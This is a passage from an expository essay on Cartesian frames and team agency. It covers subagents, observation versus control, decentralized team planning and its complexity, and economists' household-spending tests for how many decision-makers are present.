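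However, detail also reveals third people where they exist. In *Multiplicative Operations*, Jack, Kate and Luke vote at the same time for or against a party, and each of the eight possible worlds is a list of who voted for it. Jack and Kate each have two options and face four states, one for each combination of the other two people's votes. There are 16 functions in each direction, which makes 256 pairs. Only two pairs satisfy the equation, one for each way Luke can vote. The team of Jack and Kate therefore has four options and an environment with two states, as expected with Luke outside the team.

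Now suppose that the party takes place if a majority votes for it, and that the worlds record only whether it does, with 1 for a party and 0 for no party. Without duplicate columns, Jack's frame is:

| | No party either way | Jack's vote decides | Party either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote for** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Vote against** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Kate's frame is the same. Their tensor, again without duplicate columns, has six:

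| | No party | Needs both votes | Kate decides | Jack decides | Needs one vote | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both for** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only Jack for** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only Kate for** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Neither for** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only two of these columns come from majority voting. In one, Luke votes against the party, so it needs both of the other votes. In the other, he votes for it, so it needs just one. The remaining four columns come from a different voting system that the post also describes, in which a coin is flipped after everyone has voted. If it lands heads, the majority wins, and if it lands tails, a randomly chosen voter becomes dictator. Jack's and Kate's frames are each the same under both systems, so you can't tell from their frames which system is in use.

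The restriction on sub-tensors doesn't help much, because 40 of the 64 subsets of the six columns satisfy it. One of these subsets contains only "Kate decides" and "Jack decides". In that game, somebody picks either Jack or Kate as dictator, and Luke's vote never counts.

The number of states in the team's environment depends on the order of operations. It has two states if we build the team and then discard the record of votes, but six if we discard the record first. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* describes a refined model and a coarse one as two ways of dividing up the same situation. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that there is only one way to go from the detailed description to the coarse one, because each detailed world belongs to exactly one coarse world, but there may be many ways back. In the two-button game, "destroyed" could mean that the first player pressed, that the second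 did, or that both did, and the coarse table doesn't show which.

### Options that differ only in some environments

The environment also affects how many options the team has. Return to the version of the two-button game in which the worlds record only whether the Earth survives, and suppose that one of the buttons may be faulty:

| | Both buttons work | Only the first works | Only the second works |
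|---|---|---|---|
| **Both press** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only the first presses** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Only the second presses** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Neither presses** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both buttons are certain to work, only the first column is possible. The first three rows are then duplicates, so the pair has two different options. If the second button might be faulty, the first two columns are possible and the pair has three options. If either might be faulty, all three columns are possible and the pair has four.

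Two and three are prime, so the options have no non-trivial exact factoring until the third column appears. The four options then factor exactly into a choice for each player. Only the list of possible faults has changed, while the players, their buttons and the amount of detail in the worlds have stayed the same. The exact factoring disappears again if an engineer checks the wiring and rules out both faults. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of move *assuming*, which removes columns from a frame, much as committing removes rows.

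A larger environment can also destroy an exact factoring. Suppose the players can pull a lever together to cut the power, which makes both buttons useless. The lever's row is 1, 1, 1, the same as the row for "neither presses", so there are still four different options. Now add a fourth state, in which the buttons work normally but cutting the power sets off the device. The lever's row becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, while the row for "neither presses" becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. The pair now has five options, which don't factor exactly.

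Adding columns can separate duplicate rows but cannot make different rows identical, so the number of options can only stay the same or rise as the environment grows. Whether those options factor exactly can change back and forth. Factoring with duplicates is more stable. In the three-column table, each player is a multiplicative subagent of the pair whichever columns we keep, because the same two choices still combine to give every row. An exact factoring that appears when a wire comes loose is poor evidence that the system has just acquired real parts.

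### Moving choices across the boundary

So far we have changed the world outside the players, but we can also keep the world fixed and move the boundary between agent and environment. *Externalizing* moves a choice from the agent into the environment, as when "cook or eat out" became part of the environment of Alice's low-level part. *Internalizing* does the reverse.

Internalizing a choice starts with a partition F of the environment's states E into groups. The new agent picks an option a from the original set A and a group f from F. Each state of the new environment is a choice function q, which selects one state from each group. Garrabrant and colleagues write the set of all these functions as E/F and define the new frame as (F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f).

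Take someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing what the weather will be:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take it** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

To internalize the weather, we put rain and sun in separate groups. Each group contains a single state, so there is only one choice function and the new environment has one state. The new agent's four options are the four worlds in the table, so it can decide whether it rains. We have only redrawn the boundary so that the weather counts as one of the agent's choices, and nobody has gained any actual control over the weather.

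Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the original agent is always a multiplicative subagent of the agent that internalizing produces. The walker is therefore a multiplicative subagent of this rain-making agent, in the same formal sense that a footballer is a multiplicative subagent of a team. Internalizing can put any agent on a "team" with any part of its environment.

They also describe internalizing as the inverse of externalizing, which is true for Alice. If we externalize "cook or eat out" and then internalize it again, we get a frame equivalent to her original one.

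Externalizing the weather and then internalizing it doesn't give back the walker we started with. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives versions of both operations that move a chosen feature of the world, such as the weather. To externalize the weather, we group the agent's options by their effect on it. Neither taking an umbrella nor leaving it at home affects the weather, so both go into a single group. The frame doesn't change, because the weather was already outside the agent. If we then internalize the weather, we get the agent that controls the rain.

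Internalizing the weather first and then externalizing it also changes the original walker. Internalizing gives the agent four options, two with rain and two with sun. Externalizing then gives the environment the choice between the rain group and the sun group, and leaves the agent with four choice functions to pick from: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only in rain, and take it only in sun. The walker can now base her choice on the weather, as if she had looked out of the window first. Under one of the sequence's definitions, an agent observes something if internalizing it and then externalizing it gives an equivalent frame.

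Both operations change the walker because they do more than relabel its choices. Internalizing lets the agent freely choose everything it moves into the agent. Externalizing leaves the agent with a complete rule for responding to whatever it has given up. Neither operation adds anything in Alice's case, because her low-level part already has such a rule and the original Alice already makes both choices.

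### Exchanging agent and environment

In the football example, the function f(x, y, z) from the definition of a multiplicative subagent combined the choices of Winks (x), Kane (y) and the defenders (z). Winks's frame and the pair's frame differ only in whether Kane is part of the environment or part of the agent.

Taking the dual of a frame swaps its rows and columns, so the agent and environment switch roles while the function stays the same. In the dual of the pair's frame, the defence is the agent and both attackers are in its environment. In the dual of Winks's frame, the defence and Kane together are the agent and Winks is the environment. By the same definition, the defence is a multiplicative subagent of the defence and Kane together.

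Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in general. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if and only if the dual of D is a multiplicative subagent of the dual of C. The proof is short because it only swaps the roles of X and Z in the definition and leaves Y where it is. So whenever we can call Winks a member of the attacking pair, we can also call the defence a member of a team with Kane. Nobody watching the match would describe the defence that way, but the frames don't include which side Kane plays for.

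Additive subagents don't have this symmetry, because removing a row is different from removing a column. When the driver gives up the country road, she goes from three roads to two, and deleting weather states from her two-road table can't bring the third road back.

Goals could break the symmetry in the multiplicative case. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that if we attach one utility function to the agent and another to the environment, a frame looks exactly like the standard table for a two-player game. It adds that it is a bit weird to think of the environment as having a utility function. That is weird for the walker's weather, but not for the defenders, who are trying to prevent a chance. Kane is trying to create one, which is a good reason to group him with Winks, but a frame without utility functions doesn't record these goals.

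### Settling where the boundary goes

Once we have fixed the boundary, the possible states outside it and the amount of detail in the worlds, we can calculate what the pair can guarantee, which of its options are duplicates, whether two proposed members fit together as a team, and what agent we would get by moving a choice across the boundary. Anyone who starts with the same table and uses the same definitions must get the same answers.

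They may still disagree about the table, and some of those disagreements are about facts. For example, someone could find out whether a third person has a button by searching the building. How much to record about a vote depends more on what one wants to know. If Jack only wants to know whether to buy drinks, "party" and "no party" will do, but if he wants to know whether he and Kate can force a party without Luke, he needs to know how the votes turn into a decision. A third kind of disagreement is whether to group Kane with Winks or with the defenders. Both descriptions can be completely accurate, and the mathematics permits either, but one may still better describe who is playing with whom.

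## What changes when the parts know different things?

The walker had two options because she had to decide about her umbrella without knowing the weather. If she can look out of the window first, she has four:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take it** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **Never take it** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| **Take it only in rain** | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
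| **Take it only in sun** | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

Each row pairs a choice for rain with a choice for sun, and every pairing appears once. Garrabrant builds this table from two smaller ones, one with only the rain column and one with only the sun column. Each has two rows, "take it" and "leave it". The *product* of the two tables, written &, has a row for each pair of rows, one from each table, and keeps the columns of both. Only one choice in each pair takes effect, since it can't be both rainy and sunny.

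So the walker's four policies factor exactly into two parts, one that decides what to do in rain and one that decides what to do in sun. Both parts are multiplicative subagents of the walker. But they never act on the same day, and we wouldn't normally say that checking the weather makes the walker two people.

### What it means to observe something

In the theory, a property is a set of possible worlds, such as the set S of worlds in which it rains. An agent can *observe* S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that amounts to "if S, then a₀, otherwise a₁". Formally, this is an option a such that, for every state e:

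- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, and
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

The walker with four policies can observe whether it rains, but the walker with two can't, because she has no option that amounts to "take it if it rains, otherwise leave it".

An agent *controls* S if it has one option that guarantees S and another that rules it out. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both observe and control the same property, as long as its environment has at least one state. Suppose that in some state e, a₀ leads to rain and a₁ leads to sun. An agent that could observe rain would also have the option "if it rains, a₁, otherwise a₀". In state e, that option could not lead to rain, because it would then have to give the same world as a₁, which is sunny. It could not lead to sun either, because it would then have to give the same world as a₀, which is rainy. So if an agent can observe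 a property, the environment alone determines whether it holds.

The definition concerns what an agent's choices can depend on and doesn't require the agent to perceive anything. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table for the case where a meteor strikes and the walker is never born. All four policies give the same world in that column. By the definition she can observe the meteor, since "if there is a meteor, take the umbrella, otherwise leave it" gives the same results as leaving it. She also no longer controls whether she carries an umbrella, because no option puts one in her hand if she was never born.

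### Earlier and later selves

Most agents learn things between choices. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in the 2020 sequence, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees hers and picks the third. Yosef has eight options, because he picks 0 or 1 for the first digit and one of four rules for the third: pick 0, pick 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it.

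Yosef sees Zoe's digit before he picks the third, but he can't observe it in the sense just defined, because his first digit can't depend on it. To capture what he sees, the post externalizes the first digit, which moves it into the environment. The remaining agent is the later Yosef, who picks only the third digit and can observe the first two. He might see any of four pairs of digits and has two choices for each, so he has 2⁴ = 16 options.

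The later Yosef has 16 options, twice as many as the whole Yosef, even though he controls less. Like Alice's low-level part, he needs a rule that covers each outcome of a choice he doesn't make, and half of the rule goes unused. The two choices of first digit and his 16 rules make 32 combinations, and each of the whole Yosef's eight options matches four of them. So the later Yosef is a multiplicative subagent of the whole Yosef, by a factoring with duplicates.

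The post proves that this holds generally. An agent's later selves form a nested sequence of multiplicative subagents, which can only lose control and gain observations as time passes. Each of these subagents is the agent from some moment onwards. A single time slice is instead what the agent at one moment has that the agent at the next moment lacks. In Yosef's case, this is the part that picks the first digit.

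### One player for each decision

Game theorists had divided people this way decades earlier. They draw a game as a tree of positions and group them into *information sets*, which MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) defines as sets of positions that a player can't tell apart. Yosef has five information sets, one before anyone has written a digit and one for each pair of digits he might see later. In 1953 Harold Kuhn, who gave the tree its modern form, suggested imagining a separate agent at each information set, though mainly as an aid to interpretation.

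Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, formalized Kuhn's image. In his *agent normal form*, or agent form, each information set belongs to a separate player, and all the players who come from one person receive that person's payoff. Yosef becomes five players with two choices each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, the same 32 as before.

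Selten introduced the agent form because the ordinary table of strategies and payoffs leaves out some of what is in the game tree. The table doesn't show whether a strategy would still be sensible at positions the players don't expect to reach. This matters for Cartesian frames because *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes much of the theory as trying to infer the tree from the table. Selten's point suggests that this can't fully succeed when the entries are payoffs. A table whose entries describe the whole course of events provides more information about the tree.

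One way to model a person is to treat each of her decisions as a separate player's. In the version that Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) study, a player controls only the decision in front of her and takes her conduct elsewhere as given. They note that this restriction doesn't affect outcomes if she has perfect recall, meaning that she forgets nothing. But it can matter if players may make mistakes. *Perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) discusses a game in which a woman can keep a move for herself or hand it to someone else. Whoever gets the move chooses whether both receive a payoff of 1 or both receive 0.

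If she is one agent, she has no reason to hand over the move, because she can keep it and pick the 1. But in the agent form, the woman who decides whether to keep the move and the woman who would later use it are different players, and either might make a mistake. If she thinks her later self is more likely to make one than the other person is, handing over the move is her best choice, and Selten's definition of a perfect equilibrium allows it. As Blume and Meier put it, she is then more certain of the other player's conduct than of her own. They cite the economist Jean-François Mertens, who preferred a rival definition for this reason. So even with the same choices and payoffs, what is reasonable for her depends on whether she and her later self are one agent or two.

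In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treat bridge as a game between two players, each made up of two people. Bridge partners share a score but see different cards, and they may tell each other about their cards only through their bids and the cards they play. A partnership treated as one player is therefore forgetful, since it knows North's cards when North bids but no longer knows them when South bids.

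Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*, and they often use the same mathematics to study forgetful individuals and partners who can't talk freely. In both cases, someone has to act without information that was available elsewhere in the same "player". Luca Carminati's doctoral thesis, for example, covers both teams facing an opponent and players with imperfect recall. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) find that such games are hard to solve in general but become tractable under some restrictions suggested by bridge bidding.

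### Two parts with one bit each

A small task shows how this lack of information can make a team do worse. Ann sees a bit x, which is 0 or 1, and chooses a bit a. Ben sees a bit y and chooses a bit b. Neither sees the other's bit or choice. They succeed if their choices differ when x and y are both 1, and match in every other case.

A single controller that sees both bits can receive four pairs of observations and choose any of four pairs of actions for each, so it has 4⁴ = 256 deterministic joint policies (rules that give every part's action for each combination of observations). Ann has only four policies: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy her bit, or reverse it. Ben has the same four, so together they have 4 × 4 = 16 joint policies.

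The controller can always succeed, since it only has to pick a suitable pair of actions for each pair of bits. Two of the four pairs of actions are right in each case, so 2⁴ = 16 of its 256 policies succeed every time. Ann and Ben can't use any of these. Let a₀ and a₁ be Ann's choices after seeing 0 and 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be Ben's. To succeed every time, they would need:

- a₀ = b₀, for when both see 0,
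- a₀ = b₁, for when only Ben sees 1,
- a₁ = b₀, for when only Ann sees 1, and
- a₁ ≠ b₁, for when both see 1.

The first three conditions make all four choices equal, which contradicts the last. So any policies Ann and Ben adopt fail for at least one pair of bits. If the four pairs are equally likely, Ann and Ben succeed at most 75 per cent of the time. They can achieve this by always choosing 0, which fails only when both see 1.

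The size of the gap depends on how the bits are related. Ann and Ben can satisfy any three of the conditions, so their best policy fails only for the least likely pair of bits. If they always see the same bit, two of the pairs never occur, and they can succeed every time. For example, Ann can copy her bit while Ben always chooses 0. They still act separately, but this no longer puts them at a disadvantage because each knows what the other knows.

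Under the formal definition of observing, a team can observe less than its members do. If the worlds record both bits and both choices, Ann can observe x and Ben can observe y, but the pair, taken as one agent with 16 options, can observe neither. To observe x, the pair would need an option for every rule of the form "if x is 0, use this joint policy, otherwise use that one". Ben can't follow such a rule when his part differs between the two joint policies, because he doesn't know x. The single controller can observe both bits.

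Both sets of joint policies factor exactly. Ann and Ben's 16 are the product of Ann's four policies and Ben's four. The controller's 256 are the product of 16 rules for choosing a and 16 rules for choosing b, all of which can use both bits. So the controller has the same options as two people who each see both bits. We can tell from the set of 256 that both bits are available for both choices, but not whether one agent makes them or two.

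### Testing a joint policy

A joint policy π *factors given the observations* if there are rules f and g such that π(x, y) = (f(x), g(y)) for every x and y. We can test this for a deterministic policy by holding Ann's bit fixed, changing Ben's, and seeing whether Ann's choice changes, then doing the same with their roles swapped. If Ann's choice changes with Ben's bit, information about that bit must be reaching whatever makes her choice.

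Passing the test proves much less than failing it, which rules out separate parts that know only their own bits. A single controller who sees both bits could also pass, because it might choose 0 every time and so behave exactly as Ann and Ben do when they follow their best policy.

Randomness complicates matters. Suppose that before they see their bits, Ann and Ben toss a coin and agree to both choose 0 if it lands heads and both choose 1 if it lands tails. Their choices now match perfectly, although neither knows anything about the other's bit. Anyone who took correlated choices as a sign of communication would be wrong. If r is the result of whatever random process they share, their behaviour has the form

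P(a, b | x, y) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(a | x, r) · P(b | y, r).

The choices are independent given r, but they may be dependent when r is unknown. Without shared randomness, the probability is P(a | x) · P(b | y).

Shared randomness doesn't help Ann and Ben. Once they have tossed the shared coin and any private coins, they are following one of the 16 deterministic joint policies, each of which succeeds at most 75 per cent of the time. An average of these policies can't do better than the best of them. So if Ann and Ben succeed 90 per cent of the time over a long run of random bits, something other than a shared coin must explain it.

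To see that information is crossing between Ann and Ben, one has to compare their choices with each other and with both bits. Looking at each person's choices separately isn't enough. A controller that sees both bits could toss a coin to choose a, then set b equal to a unless both bits are 1. It would succeed every time, but Ann's choice would be 0 half the time whatever bit Ben saw, and Ben's would be 0 half the time whatever bit Ann saw.

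If Ann can send Ben her bit, their best success rate rises from 75 per cent to 100, even if he sends nothing back. She can always choose 0 while he chooses 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Ann still has four policies, but Ben now has 16, so they have 64 joint policies, four of which always succeed.

The test therefore depends on a complete list of what each part can observe. A bridge player learns something about her partner's cards from his bid, and someone who left the bids off the list would wrongly conclude that the partners were secretly sharing information. The bits must also be unpredictable, because Ann and Ben could succeed every time without sending a message if they had the list of bits in advance. Even with unpredictable bits, two people who share entangled quantum particles can succeed about 85 per cent of the time without communicating, in what physicists call the CHSH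 game. But for footballers and office workers, a rate above 75 per cent on unpredictable bits is good evidence that they are passing information to each other or that something else sees both bits.

### A coordinator who hands out rules

Team decision theory, which studies people or machines that pursue a common objective with different information, suggests that Ann and Ben can be a single agent even if they don't share what they know. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the members know in common. The coordinator gives each member a *prescription*, which is a rule for turning that member's private information into an action, and the members follow their rules.

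Their first example has two controllers who both see one common bit. Each also sees one private bit and chooses one bit. A controller's strategy picks a bit for each of the four combinations it might see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 16 × 16 = 256 joint strategies. (The match with the single controller's 256 policies above is a coincidence.) The coordinator sees the common bit and gives each controller one of four prescriptions for using its private bit, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions. It can find the best pair separately for each value of the common bit, so it has to evaluate only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256 joint strategies.

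Nayyar and colleagues extend this to members who act repeatedly and share some of their information as they go. They prove that any strategy the members could follow corresponds to one the coordinator could follow with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator's problem is then a standard one for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, where the unknowns include the members' private observations and memories as well as the state of the outside world.

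No member has to act as the coordinator. Its prescriptions depend only on information that all members share, so each member can work them out alone, as long as they all use the same method. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) therefore uses the term "virtual coordinator".

Reasoning as a team can also help when no individual can improve the plan alone. Suppose Winks and Kane would create a better chance on the left than on the right, but Winks is set on passing right and Kane on running right. Neither can do better by changing only his own part, since a pass and a run in different channels create nothing. Nayyar and colleagues call such a plan *person-by-person optimal* and point out that it may not be the best plan overall. A coordinator compares pairs of rules, so it would send both players left.

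The coordinator gives Ann and Ben no new knowledge. Because they have no information in common when they act, it has to choose one of their 16 joint policies in advance, and it too succeeds at most 75 per cent of the time. If Ann's bit became common knowledge, the coordinator could succeed every time. When Ann's bit is 0, it would tell both of them to choose 0. When her bit is 1, it would tell Ann to choose 0 and Ben to copy his own bit.

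We can still treat a team as one agent when its members know different things, but its options are then the joint policies that factor given the members' observations, and the team may never learn some of what its members see. This also assumes that the members share an objective and will follow the rules, so it would be a poor description of two bridge partners who are working against each other.

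### What separation costs

Finding the best rules for a team can be much harder than finding the best plan for one agent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, work that dates from about 2000, compare several planning problems. In each, a system moves from state to state over a limited number of steps, and the question is whether some policy earns at least a given total reward:

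| Who acts | What they see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | the whole state | P-complete |
| **One agent** | part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| **Two or more agents** | their own observations | NEXP-complete |
| **Three or more agents** | their own observations, which together reveal the whole state | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains those that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no method can solve all the team problems in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, compared with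 exponential time for one agent who sees part of the state.

Their proof uses a puzzle much like Ann and Ben's. Two agents each see the position of one square on a large grid and have to name a tile for it. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are next to each other, the tiles must fit together. The tile in the top left corner must also be of a given type. A controller who saw both squares would need only two suitable tiles. Separate agents need rules that work for every pair of squares they might see, and such rules exist only if the whole grid can be tiled correctly. On a grid 1,024 squares wide, revealing both positions one binary digit at a time takes 40 steps, but each agent's rule has to cover more than a million squares.

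The last row of the table shows that the difficulty doesn't come simply from a lack of information. Bernstein and colleagues take a team of two and add a third agent who sees the whole state but has only one action, which affects nothing. The team now collectively knows the whole state, but planning for it is as hard as before, because the two agents whose actions matter still don't have the third agent's information.

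A coordinator turns the team's problem into a single agent's problem, but the new problem can be exponentially larger because the coordinator has to choose among rules. A member who has five private bits and chooses one bit has 2³² possible rules, or more than four billion. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control* and the coordinator construction are therefore compatible. One can always describe such a team as one decision-maker, but the description may be too large to use.

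Planning for a team can be hard even when a single planner works out everyone's rules in advance, as Bernstein and colleagues assume, and the agents divide only the carrying out. Their results concern the worst case, and some teams are much easier to plan for. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose actions and observations don't affect one another's, but whose observations together reveal the whole state. Planning for them is NP-complete, so a computer can at least check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action has the same cost, the problem is P-complete, just as it is for one agent who sees everything.

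## Can behaviour alone reveal more than one agent?

The test for joint policies needs a list of what each part observes and does, which an economist studying a couple's shopping usually doesn't have. Spending surveys record what the household bought and how much it spent, but not who wanted what or how the couple settled their disagreements. Economists have still worked out how such records would look if one person with fixed tastes made every decision, and how they could differ if two people did.

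### How one shopper responds to prices

When wine becomes dearer, a shopper may buy less of it for two reasons. It costs more compared with other things, and her money no longer goes as far. To isolate the first reason, economists work out what she would buy if she also received just enough extra money to afford her old purchases. The *Slutsky matrix*, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, is a table of these compensated responses, with a row for each good and a column for each price. If qᵢ is the quantity of good i, pⱼ the price of good j and x her total spending, the entries are

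Sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ · ∂qᵢ/∂x.

The first term is her response to the price, and the second is her response to the extra money.

If she maximizes a single utility function, the matrix is symmetric, so a small rise in the price of wine changes how many books she buys by exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of books changes how much wine she buys. To see why, consider how much more money she needs to stay as well off when both prices rise by a penny. If wine goes up first, then when books go up she needs an extra penny for each book she now buys, including any she switched to because wine became more expensive. If books go up first, the extra money instead includes a penny for each unit of wine she switched to because books became more expensive. The final prices are the same in either order, so the total must be the same, and the two switches must be equal.

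This argument relies on a fixed standard of what makes her well off. A couple can have one too. Say that Nina and Omar have £800 a month and always split it equally. Nina spends half of her money on books and half on food, and Omar spends half of his on wine and half on food. If we measure each good in units that cost £1, they buy 200 units of books, 200 of wine and 400 of food. This table shows how their purchases change, to the nearest tenth of a unit, when one price rises by 1 per cent and we compensate them:

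| | Books up 1% | Wine up 1% | Food up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Books bought** | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| **Wine bought** | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| **Food bought** | +1 | +1 | −2 |

The table is symmetric even though two people with different tastes are spending the money. It matches the table for one person who spends a quarter of her budget on books, a quarter on wine and half on food. In general, a household that maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem on group preferences, will pass the single-shopper test as long as the weights never change, so passing doesn't show that there is only one person.

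### When the balance between two people shifts

Now suppose that Nina gets a larger share when wine is dear. Whenever the price of wine rises by 1 per cent relative to food, a quarter of a percentage point of the total budget moves from Omar to Nina, and it moves back when the relative price falls. The table becomes:

| | Books up 1% | Wine up 1% | Food up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Books bought** | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
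| **Wine bought** | +0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| **Food bought** | +1 | +1 | −2 |

The couple now buys 1.5 more units of books when the price of wine rises, but only 0.5 more units of wine when the price of books rises. No single shopper with fixed tastes would respond this way.

The new table differs from the old one by 0, +1, −1 in the books row and by 0, −1, +1 in the wine row, while the food row is unchanged. These differences form a matrix of *rank* one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row, here 0, 1, −1.

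Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, show that this holds for any two-person household whose decisions are efficient, meaning that it couldn't make one member better off without making the other worse off. Such a household acts as if it maximized μ · u₁ + (1 − μ) · u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the members' utilities and the weight μ can depend on prices and total spending. If μ were fixed, the household would have a symmetric matrix, T. When μ varies, the chain rule gives

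Sᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ + (∂qᵢ/∂μ) · (∂μ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ · ∂μ/∂x).

Each entry in the added part is a number for the good times a number for the price, so the added part has rank at most one. However many prices affect the balance between two people, they can only shift it towards one or the other, and each shift changes the household's purchases in the same proportions.

Checking this condition requires at least five goods. With fewer, any asymmetry fits a symmetric matrix plus one of rank one. Since the budget ties the purchases together, we can leave out one good, which leaves a four-by-four table when there are five. The table contains six pairs of mirror-image entries. Let mᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − Sⱼᵢ be the difference within a pair. A single shopper must have all six differences equal to zero. An efficient couple only has to satisfy one equation:

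m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0.

So the couple's condition is a real restriction, but a much weaker one.

One person can also produce Nina and Omar's second table. Petra lives alone on £800 a month and buys the same things as they do, but feels guilty about drinking expensive wine. Whenever the price of wine rises by 1 per cent relative to food, she moves an eighth of a percentage point of her budget from wine to books. Her purchases match every entry in the couple's table, because μ in the formula could just as well measure Petra's guilt as Nina's bargaining power. The asymmetry is evidence against one stable set of preferences, but it doesn't show that two people are involved.

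### Single people and couples in Canada

That makes it important to run the same test on people who live alone. Browning and Chiappori used Canadian surveys of household spending, which included one-person and two-person households. They rejected symmetry for the couples but not for the single people. They then tested the weaker condition on the couples and couldn't reject it.

Single people also feel guilty, learn about products and make mistakes. If these were enough to explain the couples' asymmetry, we would expect single people to show it too. The comparison is therefore better evidence for two decision-makers than the couples' results alone. People's tastes may change when they move in together, but a lasting change wouldn't break the symmetry unless living together also made their tastes respond to prices in a new way.

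The comparison still has weaknesses. A test can miss a small asymmetry, so failing to reject symmetry for single people doesn't show that their purchases are symmetric. The surveys also didn't observe the same couple at every set of prices, so economists have to compare different households and assume that those with similar characteristics have similar tastes. If the couples who faced high wine prices happened to be keener readers, their purchases could look asymmetric even if each couple behaved like a single shopper.

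Another test is whether a household's purchases depend on who receives its income. If the household acts as one agent, moving £4 of income from Omar to Nina should not change what it buys, because the total stays the same. Economists call this *income pooling*. If the move instead lets Nina spend £4 more and Omar £4 less, the couple will buy two more units of books and two fewer of wine. According to *Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, researchers have rejected income pooling in many settings. But a change in who earns the money can also change what people need. If Nina earns more because she has taken a job that requires a lot of reading, she may buy more books for work even if the couple pools its income.

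### How many people are deciding?

The same mathematics gives a test for larger households. With K efficient decision-makers there are K − 1 independent ways for the balance to shift, so the matrix is symmetric plus a matrix of rank at most K − 1. The number of goods needed before the data could conflict with this is 2K + 1:

| Decision-makers | Greatest rank of the added matrix | Goods needed |
|---|---|---|
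| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |

The condition gets easier to satisfy with each extra decision-maker. If the survey records only six goods, three decision-makers can account for any asymmetry.

Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2008), in *Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?*, use restrictions of this kind to infer a minimum number of decision-makers. They used the Family Expenditure Surveys to study British households with two adults and a child aged 16 or over. They conclude that it may be wrong to leave daughters, and children aged 16 to 21, out of the household's decision-making.

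The test gives only a minimum because it counts independent shifts in the balance. A teenager whose influence never changes adds nothing to the rank, however large that influence is. One parent whose tastes respond to prices in two independent ways can add as much to the rank as two extra people. Attributing the result to the teenager is more natural if we already know she lives there, but we learn that from the survey's list of household members, not from its list of purchases.

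All of these tests also assume that households are efficient, and some aren't. The economist Christopher Udry found that households in rural Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than men's, other things being equal. They could have grown more by moving some labour and fertilizer from the men's plots to the women's. Two people who waste resources this way can fail the test for an efficient couple, and someone who took the count literally would then conclude that the household had at least three members.

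### Following the same couples over time

Some economists look for direct contradictions between purchases instead of estimating a Slutsky matrix. Suppose that in one week books cost £1 and wine £2 a bottle, and a shopper buys one book and two bottles. She spends £5, though two books and one bottle would have cost only £4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two books and one bottle for £5, though her old basket would have cost only £4. Each week she turns down the basket she buys in the other week, even though it is cheaper. If she always prefers more to less, no single set of stable preferences explains both choices.

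These choices are easy to explain if two people made them. Omar might have decided what to buy in the first week and Nina in the second. Two weeks of shopping can never rule out a couple, since each person could have been in charge for one week. Only a longer record could contain choices that are inconsistent even if two people made them.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied tests of this kind to the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey. The survey returns to the same households over time, so they could check each couple against its own earlier purchases without assuming that similar people have the same tastes. In an earlier version (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005), they rejected the single-agent model but not the most general model of an efficient couple.

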